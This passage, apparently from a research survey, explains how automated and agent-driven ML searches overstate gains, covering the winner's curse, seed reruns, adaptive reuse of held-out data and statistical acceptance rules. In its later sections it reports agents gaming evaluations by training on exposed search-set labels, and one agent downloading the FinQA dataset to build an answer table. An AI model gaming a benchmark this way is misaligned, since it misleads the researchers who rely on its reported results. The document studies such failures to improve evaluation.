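$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

Here $c$ is the error that all the candidates in a round share, and $\eta_k$ is the candidate's own error, with standard deviation $e_\eta$. On average, the measured gain of the best of $K$ candidates is too high by

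$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\Delta}_{\text{best}} - \Delta_{\text{best}}] = \frac{e_\eta^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e_\eta^2}}\;\kappa_K + \mathbb{E}[c]$$

The shared error $c$ averages zero on fresh examples and never affects which of the four scores highest. But it matters when the loop also requires the measured gain to be positive, because rounds in which $c$ happened to be positive are more likely to meet that condition.

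The same condition can make harmful changes look like progress. If a single change actually lowers accuracy by one standard error, the loop will still accept it about 16% of the time. In those cases the measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the log records an average improvement of about half a standard error.

Most proposals were harmful. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the instruction they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task, and the average effect on accuracy ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Using a larger model to write the new versions made little difference. First-round versions did much better on TREC, where 75% to 100% improved on the one-sentence starting instruction.

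Hu and Tang tested the formula, adjusted for the requirement of a positive gain, on 72 changes that loops had accepted in their first round. With 16 examples in the search set, the measured gains were too high by 9.1 points on average, and the formula predicted 9.0. With 64 examples the figures were 3.2 and 3.8, and with 256 they were 0.1 and 1.3. Some individual predictions were further off than these averages. For Banking77 with 16 examples, the formula predicted 7.0 points, but the measured gain was too high by 12.9.

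The loops reused the same search set over a full run of 20 rounds, which can add to the inflation. By the end, the score on a 16-example search set was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on the 600 other examples. With 256 examples, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These figures come from a study by Hu and Tang, who fixed its predictions and design before the first run.

Several of the predictions failed or held only in part:

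- They expected the gap to shrink with a larger search set. It shrank in all four combinations of model and task, but for Banking77 the result narrowly missed statistical significance.
- They expected a larger search set to produce better instructions. It did on TREC, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but there was no clear improvement on GSM8K.
- Earlier runs had suggested that loops with 16 examples would make Banking77 accuracy worse. In the new runs, accuracy ended 0.6 points below the start, which is within the noise, while the search score rose by 12.5 points.
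- They tested two stricter rules for accepting changes, and neither gave better final results than accepting any measured gain.

The exaggeration also appeared with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and with GEPA, a published program for optimising instructions. In each of these searches, the search set had 16 examples:

| Search | Task | Gain on the search set (points) | Gain on 600 other examples (points) |
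|---|---|---|---|
| Loop starting from a good instruction | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Loop starting from a good instruction | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| GEPA | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

GEPA's search score overstated its gain by nearly the same amount on TREC and Banking77, but the real gain was large on TREC and close to zero on Banking77. An inflated score is therefore not evidence that a method is worthless.

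Hu and Tang tried two ways of correcting the reported gain. The first, shrinkage based on the loop's own logs, cut the average exaggeration with 16 examples from 10.8 points to 0.7. It still left errors of up to 8.5 points for some combinations of model and task, because it can't remove an error that all the candidates share. The second scored the starting and final instructions on 64 examples the loop had never used. This required 10% more evaluations and removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points, roughly the size of the average real gain. Hu and Tang calculate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred examples.

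### Scores from a model that has not changed

In the examples so far, a method with no effect scores zero on average. That is a reasonable assumption for simple accuracy, but researchers also use more complicated measures, such as how many problems a model has learned to solve since training began. Some of these are well above zero even when the model has not changed. The measured null is the value the whole pipeline produces for an unchanged model.

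*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this exaggeration in self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds and gave an untrained copy the same tests. When the untrained copy gave one answer to each of 200 mathematics problems, then did so again, it appeared to have learned 6 problems and forgotten 9. The model always chose the most probable next token, which should give the same answer every time, but servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the arithmetic slightly. Sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. When the researchers instead judged each problem by the share of correct answers in 128 attempts, the untrained copy appeared to learn nothing and forget one problem.

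A popular measure of new abilities had a worse flaw. It counts a problem as newly solvable if the original model failed all 128 attempts and the trained model succeeds at least once. By this measure, the untrained copy gained 7 (28%) of the 25 competition problems it had previously failed. This happens because a model with a small chance of solving a problem can still fail 128 times in a row. If the chance is 1% per attempt, the model has about a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts and about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128, so the problem has about a 20% chance of being counted as a new ability.

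Each of these seven apparent gains depended on a single correct answer, so requiring two would remove them all and seemed to reduce the null to zero. But Xu and colleagues had also evaluated the untrained model at the start of each training experiment. Across the 110 ordered pairs of the eleven evaluations, the stricter measure averaged 5.8%. One self-training run scored 4.8%, which would have looked like a small real gain against a null of zero but was less than an unchanged model scores on average.

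A null measured only once is a noisy estimate. When Xu and colleagues used only four of the eleven evaluations, the null ranged from 2.2% to 9.8% depending on which four they chose. With nine evaluations, it stayed within two percentage points of the value from all eleven.

They eventually dropped the measure. Instead, they pooled all eleven evaluations, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested each problem separately for a significant rise. When they held out one untrained evaluation and treated it as a trained model, the test found no gains in any of eleven tries. To check that the test could detect a real gain, they included a positive control, a model trained on answers from a stronger one. The test found improvements on 8 to 11 of the 22 hardest problems for that model, compared with 0 to 2 for the self-trained ones.

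Some effects of self-training were clearly larger than the changes measured in an unchanged model. Of 1,163 medium-difficulty problems, the model lost the ability to solve 88 because of one form of self-training and 106 because of another, while the unchanged model typically appeared to lose the ability to solve 8.

A research team could measure a null for an automated search in the same way, by giving the search 100 reruns of the baseline with different seeds in place of 100 new methods and recording the best score. If a real search doesn't beat that score, luck alone could explain its winner. The team would have to repeat the measurement several times, for the reason Xu and colleagues found. The null wouldn't include any extra inflation from agents building on earlier scores.

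### Running the finalists again with new seeds

Training the same method twice can give quite different results. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, one form of self-training raised accuracy by 4.0 points with one seed and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others. So a natural check on a search is to retrain the leading candidates with seeds the search did not use.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, did this with rewards for agents that learn by trial and error in a small grid world. The rewards paid the agent for general events such as seeing something new or picking up an object, and the search looked for the payments that helped the agent learn best. One search used CMA-ES, an algorithm that concentrates on the neighbourhood of earlier successes. The other drew candidates at random. Each tried 120 candidates and scored them with three seeds on each of two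 tasks. Metoyer then retrained the top three from each search with ten new seeds per task:

| Search | Score in the search | Score with new seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

All three CMA-ES candidates beat all three random ones in the search, but on the new seeds they all fell behind the random ones.

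The winner's curse could explain why the CMA-ES candidates' scores fell, but the random candidates were also the best three of 120, so their scores should have fallen too. Metoyer suggests that the new seeds may have been harder or easier than the search seeds, and that differences between processors added noise, but tested neither explanation. Easier seeds would have raised all six scores, hiding part of the drop caused by the winner's curse. Retraining one fixed reward on both the old and the new seeds would have shown whether the new ones were easier, but all 120 retraining runs were of the six finalists.

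Metoyer then kept the better-scoring finalist from each search and trained both again with 20 more seeds per task. Averaged over the two tasks, the CMA-ES reward scored 0.59, almost the same as before, while the random-search reward fell from 0.63 to 0.58. The random-search reward had been the highest of three retests, so part of its drop may again be the winner's curse. A retest used to choose between finalists becomes part of the search, so its scores need a further check.

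Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built retraining into the process by which an agent's results are accepted. Their agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, tuned the training of small neural networks that steer a spacecraft towards a target. Before crediting any gain, they trained the baseline with ten seeds to find its mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They then retrained the agent's leading configurations with fresh seeds and accepted the best only if its new mean $\mu_R$ beat the baseline by at least two standard deviations:

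$$\frac{|\mu_R - \mu_0|}{\sigma} \geq 2$$

In the simpler of two problems, the baseline missed the target by 4.04 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The agent ran 57 experiments, and its best single run missed by 0.094 metres. The accepted configuration averaged 0.101 metres over ten fresh seeds, an improvement of 15 standard deviations. The best of 57 worthless changes would look only about 2.3 standard deviations better than the baseline, so luck cannot explain the result.

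In both problems, retraining with fresh seeds changed which configuration came out best. When the spacecraft also had to avoid a forbidden zone, the configuration with the best single run had an error score of 0.33 in that run but averaged 0.61 when retrained. Another configuration averaged 0.38 and was much more consistent, so Jain and Linares chose it.

Their threshold is strict for an average of ten runs. If the winner is about as noisy as the baseline, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about $0.45\sigma$, so a gain must exceed four standard errors to pass. This suits problems where the agent can cut the error by a factor of 40. In a search for half-point gains, the same rule would reject many real improvements, and more seeds with a lower threshold would work better.

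### What a retest can and cannot establish

Researchers need both fresh seeds and fresh data to estimate $G_{\text{testbed}}$, the method's real gain on the testbed. Hu and Tang did not need to retrain because their methods were instructions for a fixed model.

If the gain remains in the retest and its uncertainty is small enough, it is real on that testbed, though something other than the method's main idea, such as extra passes over the data, may have caused it. The retest doesn't show how reliable the search is, since another run of the same agents might find nothing. Jain and Linares ran their agent only once on each problem and list this as a limitation.

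A retest on the testbed also doesn't show how a method performs under conditions that the testbed lacks. Metoyer's CMA-ES reward scored 0.829 with 20 more seeds on one of the tasks used in the search. Metoyer then added a button that the search had not included, which let the agents collect the extra reward without doing the task, and the score fell to 0.136.

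## Does a search overfit held-out data that it queries again and again?

Adaptive reuse can add to the winner's curse because the agent reads each score before it writes the next candidate. In theory, this reuse can make a search set badly misleading after about as many queries as the set has examples, but reused benchmarks have been much more reliable than that, and so have the search sets in most experiments with agents.

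### How an agent can score 60% by guessing

Suppose an agent that knows nothing about the answers submits 500 lists of random guesses to a search set of 5,000 yes-or-no questions. Each list scores about 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and the best list scores about 52.1% because of the winner's curse alone.

The agent then reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%. The lists now average about 50.6% on these questions, slightly better than chance. Finally, the agent submits a majority vote among the 500 lists. The small advantages add up, and the vote scores about 60%. On new questions it would still be right half the time.

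| Lists submitted | Exaggeration from picking the best list (points) | Exaggeration from the majority vote (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2.6 | 29 |

As the number of lists grows, the best list's score becomes only slightly more inflated, but the inflation in the vote's score grows roughly with the square root of that number. Only the final submission used earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to overfit the held-out data.

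Agents combine models that scored well and keep small changes that each raised the score. Both habits can accumulate chance gains in the same way as submitting random guesses, which no sensible agent does.

### How much data adaptive queries need

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) generalize the problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. An analyst asks for the average of some quantity over a population, such as a classifier's error rate, and receives an estimate based on $n$ examples. The analyst can use earlier answers to choose the next question. The paper studies how many questions can be answered from the $n$ examples with an error of at most $\tau$.

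If the analyst fixes all $k$ questions in advance, the answer is simple. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that any one average is far from the truth. The union bound then adds up these probabilities over all the questions:

$$\Pr[\text{some error exceeds } \tau] \leq 2k\,e^{-2\tau^2 n}$$

With 50 classifiers and 5,000 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality implies that all 50 scores are within 2.8 points of their true values with 95% probability. But the inequality applies only to classifiers chosen without looking at those examples, so this bound doesn't hold when a search uses earlier scores on them to choose later classifiers.

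Dwork and colleagues compared how much data different arrangements need:

| Questions | Answers | Examples needed (ignoring constants) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Plain averages | $\log k / \tau^2$ |
| Adaptive | Plain averages | Grows in proportion to $k$ in the worst case |
| Adaptive | Averages with added noise | $\sqrt{k}\,(\log k)^{3/2} / \tau^{5/2}$ |
| Adaptive, but in only $r$ rounds | A method that charges only for rounds that cause overfitting | $r \log k / \tau^2$ |

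Noise makes the answers more reliable because it stops the analyst from learning the quirks of the sample, and a question that doesn't depend on those quirks gets a fair answer. With enough noise, no single example can noticeably change any answer. Privacy researchers call this property differential privacy and use it to protect people's records. In the guessing example, noise of a few percentage points would hide which lists had scored 50.3% and which 49.7%, so the agent could not tell which ones to reverse.

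Dwork and colleagues also found a method that can answer almost exponentially many adaptive questions, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes in the data. In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about $n^3$ adaptive questions using a sample of $n$ examples. Their proof constructs an analyst who works out which examples are in the sample, one at a time, using about $n^2$ questions for each. Once the analyst knows nearly all of them, they can easily find a question whose answer on the sample differs from its answer on the population. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) then gave a nearly optimal version of this result, and Dwork and colleagues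 put the limit at about $n^2$.

For 5,000 examples, $n^2$ is 25 million, so a loop that makes a few hundred queries stays far below that limit. The square-root growth in the guessing example matters more in practice because it begins with the first few queries.

### A leaderboard that reveals less

Kaggle shows contestants a public score during a competition and ranks them at the end on separate, private data. The public score therefore has the same weakness as an agent's search set. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that gives contestants less to exploit:

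1. Score the new submission on the search set.
2. If it beats the best score so far by more than a margin $\eta$, publish its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

In the guessing example, nearly all the lists would get the same reply, and the agent would not learn which ones to reverse.

The proof that this works counts possible transcripts, meaning complete records of the leaderboard's replies. Each improvement is at least about $\eta$, so there can be only about $1/\eta$ of them. To reconstruct a transcript, it is enough to know when the improvements happened and what the new scores were. After $k$ submissions there are therefore at most $2^B$ possible transcripts, with

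$$B = \left(\frac{1}{\eta} + 2\right)\log_2\frac{4k}{\eta}$$

Each transcript determines the contestant's next submission, so the submissions that could occur form a fixed list. The list may be very long, but it doesn't depend on the search set, so the union bound applies to it.

The error of the Ladder's best score is at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, while an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with $\sqrt{k}$. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even for submissions fixed in advance.

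The guarantee is weak for search sets of ordinary size. With 5,000 examples and 500 submissions, the formula allows an error of about 20 points even with the best choice of $\eta$. The Ladder did far better in experiments. When Blum and Hardt attacked both kinds of leaderboard, the ordinary one quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. On real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard.

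A contestant with several accounts can learn more about the held-out data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the Ladder then needs more data, in proportion to the number of accounts. This matters when many agents share a search set, as nine did in Anthropic's April study. The simplest remedy is to keep one best score for the whole group. The proof for the Ladder allows any strategy for choosing submissions, so nine agents who see only that score count as one contestant.

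### Why reused benchmarks have held up

Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2014 that Kaggle's final scores often revealed significant overfitting to the public scores. Later systematic studies found less overfitting. Recht and colleagues found that newer image classifiers still outperformed older ones on new test sets, after a decade of research on the original test sets. In a 2019 study cited by Bertran and colleagues, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Overfitting can still be severe in individual competitions, which may be why contestants' complaints made the problem seem worse.

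The worst-case theorems assume an analyst who can submit anything, including lists designed to extract the answers. Bertran and colleagues review several reasons why ordinary research overfits held-out data less.

One explanation, from Mania and colleagues, is that researchers' models tend to make similar predictions. If two classifiers disagree on only 5% of 5,000 examples, chance can shift the difference between their scores by about 0.3 points, compared with a full point if they disagree on half. Testing a hundred similar models is therefore less likely to produce a high score by chance than testing a hundred unrelated ones.

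Feldman and colleagues point out that a guesser learns much less from each score when there are many classes, because a random guess is right half the time with two classes but almost always wrong with 1,000. Zrnic and Hardt studied analysts whose behaviour is more limited than the theorems assume, for instance because they give more weight to recent results than to old ones.

Arora and Zhang focus on how briefly the winning method can be described. A researcher may have seen thousands of scores, but the final method is often just a familiar architecture, an optimiser and a few settings. A description that short can contain little information about the quirks of a particular test set.

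Reusing held-out data can still cause overfitting. Bertran and colleagues also cite a 2025 reanalysis of hyperparameter tuning, the automated search for settings such as the learning rate. In it, Schneider and colleagues found that overfitting to the validation data was common but usually mild. In some cases, though, the search chose settings that worked worse on new data than the defaults.

### Passing a method on in 32 tokens

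With human researchers, it is hard to test whether a short description is enough, because they can't forget the scores they have seen. A fresh copy of an agent has never seen them. Bertran and colleagues used this to test the idea with three agents, all running on Claude Opus:

- The explorer searches for a good model in the usual way, reading a score after each attempt.
- The compressor reads the explorer's logs and best code, then describes the method in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words).
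- The reproducer receives only this description and the training data. It has no access to the search set or the explorer's code, and it is not allowed to try out different seeds or settings.

If the explorer's score came from quirks of the search set, the reproducer should fail to match it, because 32 tokens are too few to describe the quirks of thousands of labels.

Bertran and colleagues ran the test on eight datasets. At each checkpoint, meaning each time the explorer reached a new best score, they had the compressor describe the current method:

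| Dataset | Task | Examples in the search set | Checkpoints reproduced from 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-Expr | Classify synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Folktables | Predict income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| SST-2 | Classify the sentiment of sentences | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| HH-RLHF | Predict which chat response people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| WikiText-103 | Predict text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |
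| CIFAR-100 | Train an image generator | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| ImageNet | Classify photographs | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify photographs | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |

The reproducers matched 38 of 41 checkpoints in total. Doubling the limit to 64 tokens did not change this number. On all eight datasets, the explorer's scores on the search set also stayed close to its scores on a sealed set throughout the search.

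On WikiText-103, the explorer made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. Five reproducers still matched its model when the description was cut to 16 tokens. At 8 tokens, the description left out the batch size and two other settings, and performance dropped sharply.

"Matched" is a loose term here, because a reproducer passed if its score was within 5% of the explorer's in relative terms. If the explorer's accuracy was 94%, a reproducer could score more than four points lower and still pass. On SST-2, reproducers with no description reached 91.1% on the sealed set, and the best model in a related experiment scored 94.3% on the search set, a gap small enough to pass. The result on Gene-Expr is more convincing, because reproducers with no description reached only 62%, compared with about 75% for the best model in the related experiment.

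The formal guarantee is also loose. If a description has at most $b$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the reproducer's score is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{(b+1)\ln V + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 examples, this comes to about 20 points. The formula treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although a compressor writes only strings that make sense as machine-learning advice. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge the looseness and treat the token limit as a rough measure of complexity. The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

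### What happened when agents were pushed to overfit

A test that nearly every method passes is informative only if overfitted methods fail it. Bertran and colleagues therefore tried to make their agents overfit. They told the explorer that its sole objective was to maximise validation accuracy, and let it read the search set, including the labels. On some tasks they also shrank the search set (to 200 images for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels.

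The agents responded by training on the search set. Of 102 checkpoints, 38 had a search score more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the sealed score. Reproducers working from 128-token descriptions failed to match the explorer at every one of these 38, which gives a sensitivity of 100%. They also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, which gives a specificity of 91%.

These cases were easy to catch because a model that trained on the answers loses a large advantage without them. The experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch an agent that gained one point by luck over 300 rounds, and with a 5% tolerance it probably wouldn't.

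False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use. In this experiment, 38 of the 44 failures were real cases of overfitting. If only 5% of checkpoints were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, about a third of the failures would be real cases. The others might have occurred because the description left out an important detail.

### One bit of feedback per query

Bertran and colleagues also tested a variant of the Ladder in which the explorer received only one bit after each query, indicating whether the new model had beaten the best one so far. On the sealed set, this explorer matched or slightly outperformed one that saw full scores, on all eight datasets. Apparently the agents mostly needed to know which ideas worked and made little use of the exact scores.

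Because the explorer receives so little feedback, a useful guarantee is possible for its own models. Once the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed, the explorer's behaviour depends only on the replies, so each possible sequence of replies determines one model. The possible models therefore form a fixed list, and the union bound applies to them as in the original Ladder proof.

Suppose the search stops after 50 queries or 7 improvements, whichever comes first. The first model always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to compare it with. The model at the $j$-th improvement then depends on which of the other 49 queries brought the remaining $j-1$ improvements. There are

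$$N_j = \binom{49}{j-1}$$

possibilities. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the seven improvements gives a margin of

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j / \delta_j)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_j = \frac{0.05}{7}$$

For a search set of 5,000 examples, the margins are:

| Improvement | Possible sequences ($N_j$) | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
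| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

The margin was 2.8 points for 50 models fixed in advance, so adaptive choice adds about two points by the seventh improvement. Extending the search to 500 queries would raise the last margin only to 6.0 points, but without the limit on improvements it would be about 19 points.

A more precise formula for classification accuracy cuts some of these margins by almost half. On the five classification datasets, it gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. The differences between search and sealed scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points, each within its margin.

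With margins this wide, a search can confirm large improvements but not small ones. Under the simpler formula, it would take about 440,000 examples to reduce the margin at the seventh improvement to half a point.

The guarantee also requires researchers to fix the limits on queries and improvements before the search begins. The examples must be independent draws from the population of interest, and the agent must learn nothing about them except through the replies. Even then, the guarantee covers particular trained models on fresh data from the same source, not the same method trained with a new seed or the method's performance on other datasets.

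### When the agent already knows the answers

Most of the datasets in these experiments are public, so the agent's language model may have memorised parts of the search set during training. It could then write code that suits those examples without learning anything from the scores. Neither a short description nor one-bit feedback would prevent this.

Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to think that the agents didn't recall solutions from training. The explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and the reproducers did worse when their descriptions became very short. Both observations make it unlikely that the agents recalled complete solutions, but neither rules out partial memory. Of the eight datasets, Gene-Expr is the least prone to this problem because its data are synthetic. A stronger test would use data collected after the model's training ended.

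A sealed set does not protect against memorization if it comes from the same public source as the search set. Bertran and colleagues made most of their search and sealed sets by splitting a standard public test set in half. If an agent remembered that test set, its scores on both halves would rise and the gap between them would stay small.

An agent with internet access can look up answers instead of remembering them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2, their multi-agent system, on 20 research tasks and beat the best published result on 11 of them. When they checked the code by hand, they found contaminated data or other unfair advantages in 5 of the 11. On FinQA, a set of questions about finance, an agent had downloaded the original dataset and built a table of the answers. It scored 100%, against a previous best of 78%.

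### The dispute over MLE-bench

MLE-bench tests agents on past Kaggle competitions, mainly by their medal rate, the share of attempts that would have won a medal. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) ran several agents on 22 of the competitions for 24 hours each. The agents evaluated their own solutions by cross-validation, which trains a model several times and tests it each time on a different part of the training data. They then submitted the solution with the best validation score.

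When the researchers instead picked each agent's final solution by its test score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. Toledo and colleagues called this gap systematic overfitting. They also found that for AIDE, an earlier agent, validation scores kept rising during the 24 hours while test performance levelled off and even fell slightly. Their own agents, however, kept improving in runs of up to five days.

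The 9 to 13 points overstate what better selection could achieve. The researchers used the test scores both to pick the solutions and to judge them, so the winner's curse also applies to the test set. With 30 equally good solutions, picking by test score would still show an apparent gain of about two standard errors, although no selection rule could find a better solution. Toledo and colleagues also let agents enter their three best solutions and counted the highest test score, which raised the medal rate by about 10 points. Part of that gain comes from taking the highest of three noisy scores.

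Hambardzumyan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, later blamed inconsistent scoring for the decline in long runs. Their fixed split gave the agents 80% of each competition's labelled data for training. It kept 10% as the hidden search set and the last 10% for choosing the final solution, while the competition's own test set remained separate. Their comparison with agents that did their own scoring covered 30 competitions, with three runs each. The results are average percentiles among human competitors:

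| Scoring | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and hidden | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Done by the agents | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives the differences as 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours, but the results in its table give 15.0 and 19.7. The text refers to a graph, so it may rely on a slightly different calculation. The averages have standard errors of about four points, and the advantage is large with either set of figures.

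The difference after three hours is more informative, because most of the fixed split's advantage was already there. If the split had helped mainly by preventing overfitting that builds up over a long search, its advantage should have started small and grown. The early advantage supports Hambardzumyan and colleagues' view that the agents' own scoring was unreliable from the start. In one competition, for example, an agent's code stored the correct answers as text but set the scoring function to expect numbers. The function then reported a perfect score for any predictions.

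The evidence that performance declines in long runs is weak. With the agents' own scoring, performance seems to have stopped improving between 24 and 72 hours rather than worsened. The average fell by half a point, well within the noise, and the medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%.

The evidence against overfitting also has limits. Choosing the final solution on the last 10% of the data worked about as well as choosing it on the search set. But both sets were small in some competitions, and a choice based on a small set is noisy even if the set is fresh, which could hide a modest amount of overfitting. On some tasks an agent working alone can evaluate only 1 to 20 solutions a day, so these searches may also have been too short for much adaptive overfitting.

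Agents can overfit held-out data. They did so when Bertran and colleagues gave them the labels, and in Hu and Tang's loops the scores on 16 reused examples were 13 to 20 points too high. But a gap between validation and test scores doesn't prove that the agent exploited earlier scores. Picking the best of many noisy results also produces a gap without any adaptive reuse, as do lucky splits, scoring bugs and a harder test set.

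Researchers could separate these causes by rescoring every candidate from a search on a fresh set of the same size and picking the best one again. The agent wrote the candidates without seeing this set, so only the winner's curse could inflate the new winner's score. If the original winner's score is inflated by much more, the agent probably did exploit earlier scores. A third set would provide the true scores, and scoring a simple baseline on all three sets would show whether one is harder. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' system already scores every solution on its search, selection and test sets, so they could make this comparison without training new models.

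## Which acceptance rules keep false improvements out of a long search?

Many research loops keep a current best system and decide after each round whether to replace it. The usual rule is greedy acceptance, which keeps any change that raises the score on the search set. Over hundreds of rounds, this rule accepts many false promotions, meaning changes that bring no real improvement. Stricter rules can reject nearly all of them, but they also reject real gains, and in most experiments so far they have not produced a better final system.

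### Two ways to limit errors

A test at the 5% level accepts a worthless change at most 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests of worthless changes, the chance of at least one false promotion is 64%, and with 100 tests it is over 99%. Let $R$ be the number of changes a search accepts and $V$ the number of these that are false. Statisticians limit one of two quantities:

$$\text{family-wise error rate} = \Pr[V \geq 1], \qquad \text{false discovery rate} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right]$$

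The family-wise error rate is the chance that a search accepts at least one false improvement. The false discovery rate is the expected share of accepted changes that are false improvements. If every search accepted 20 changes and exactly one was a false improvement, the false discovery rate would be 5% but the family-wise error rate would be 100%.

### Testing each change against the current system

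A paired test runs the current system and the changed one on the same examples. Only the examples on which exactly one of them is right tell us which is better. If the change is worthless, it wins each of these disagreements with a probability of at most one half. With $n_+$ wins in $M$ disagreements, the sign test gives the p-value

$$\pi(n_+, M) = \Pr\left[\text{Bin}(M, \tfrac{1}{2}) \geq n_+\right]$$

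which is the chance that $M$ coin tosses produce at least $n_+$ heads. McNemar's test is either this calculation or a close approximation to it.

Suppose the search set has 2,000 examples and the two systems disagree on 100 of them. A change must win 51 of those 100 under greedy acceptance, and 59 under a test at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of planned tests. With 200 rounds of eight candidates each, there are 1,600 tests, so the level drops to about 0.00003 and a change needs 71 wins.

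A Bonferroni correction keeps the family-wise error rate below 5% only if nobody has used the search set to design the candidates, so the guarantee doesn't hold in a loop that reuses its search set.

### Betting on each disagreement

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) replaces the fixed-size test with a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and goes through the disagreements one by one, betting half its current wealth each time that the changed system is right. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the examples run out first.

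If the change is worthless, the bets are fair at best, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. This bound holds whenever the test stops, so statisticians call the test anytime-valid. Eight wins in a row are enough, so PACE can accept an obvious improvement after very few examples.

Staking half the wealth makes PACE poor at detecting modest gains. In the long run, the wealth shrinks unless the change wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. If a change wins 60% of them, PACE would accept it less than half the time, however many examples were available. With smaller bets, PACE would detect such a change more reliably but take longer to accept an obvious improvement.

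Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems. A separate language model proposed changes to their instructions. The search set had 40 examples. The starting instruction contained a planted harmful line, so one large real improvement was available. Over five seeds, greedy acceptance made 3 to 3.5 changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. PACE accepted only the real improvement in every run and used about 18% fewer evaluations. A fixed-size paired test made the same decisions as PACE.

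The three rules differed less in their final results. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, all three gained 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, with a standard deviation of 30 across seeds. When Shawn made the planted line less harmful, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE only 14, even though 17% of the changes greedy acceptance let through were false improvements.

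PACE's 5% limit on false promotions applies to each candidate separately, so a search that tests 200 worthless candidates could still promote ten of them on average. The proof also doesn't cover how earlier scores affect later candidates, which Shawn treats as a question for experiments.

### Spending an error budget over time

Online false discovery control limits errors over a whole stream of tests, without needing to know how many there will be. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built a research system around one such method, LORD. At test $t$, LORD accepts a change if its p-value is at most

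$$\alpha_t = \gamma_t W_0 + (\alpha - W_0)\sum_{j:\,\tau_j < t} \gamma_{t-\tau_j}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target false discovery rate, $W_0$ is the starting budget, $\tau_j$ is the time of the $j$-th discovery, and the weights $\gamma$ sum to 1 and mostly decline over time. Each discovery adds to the budget for later tests.

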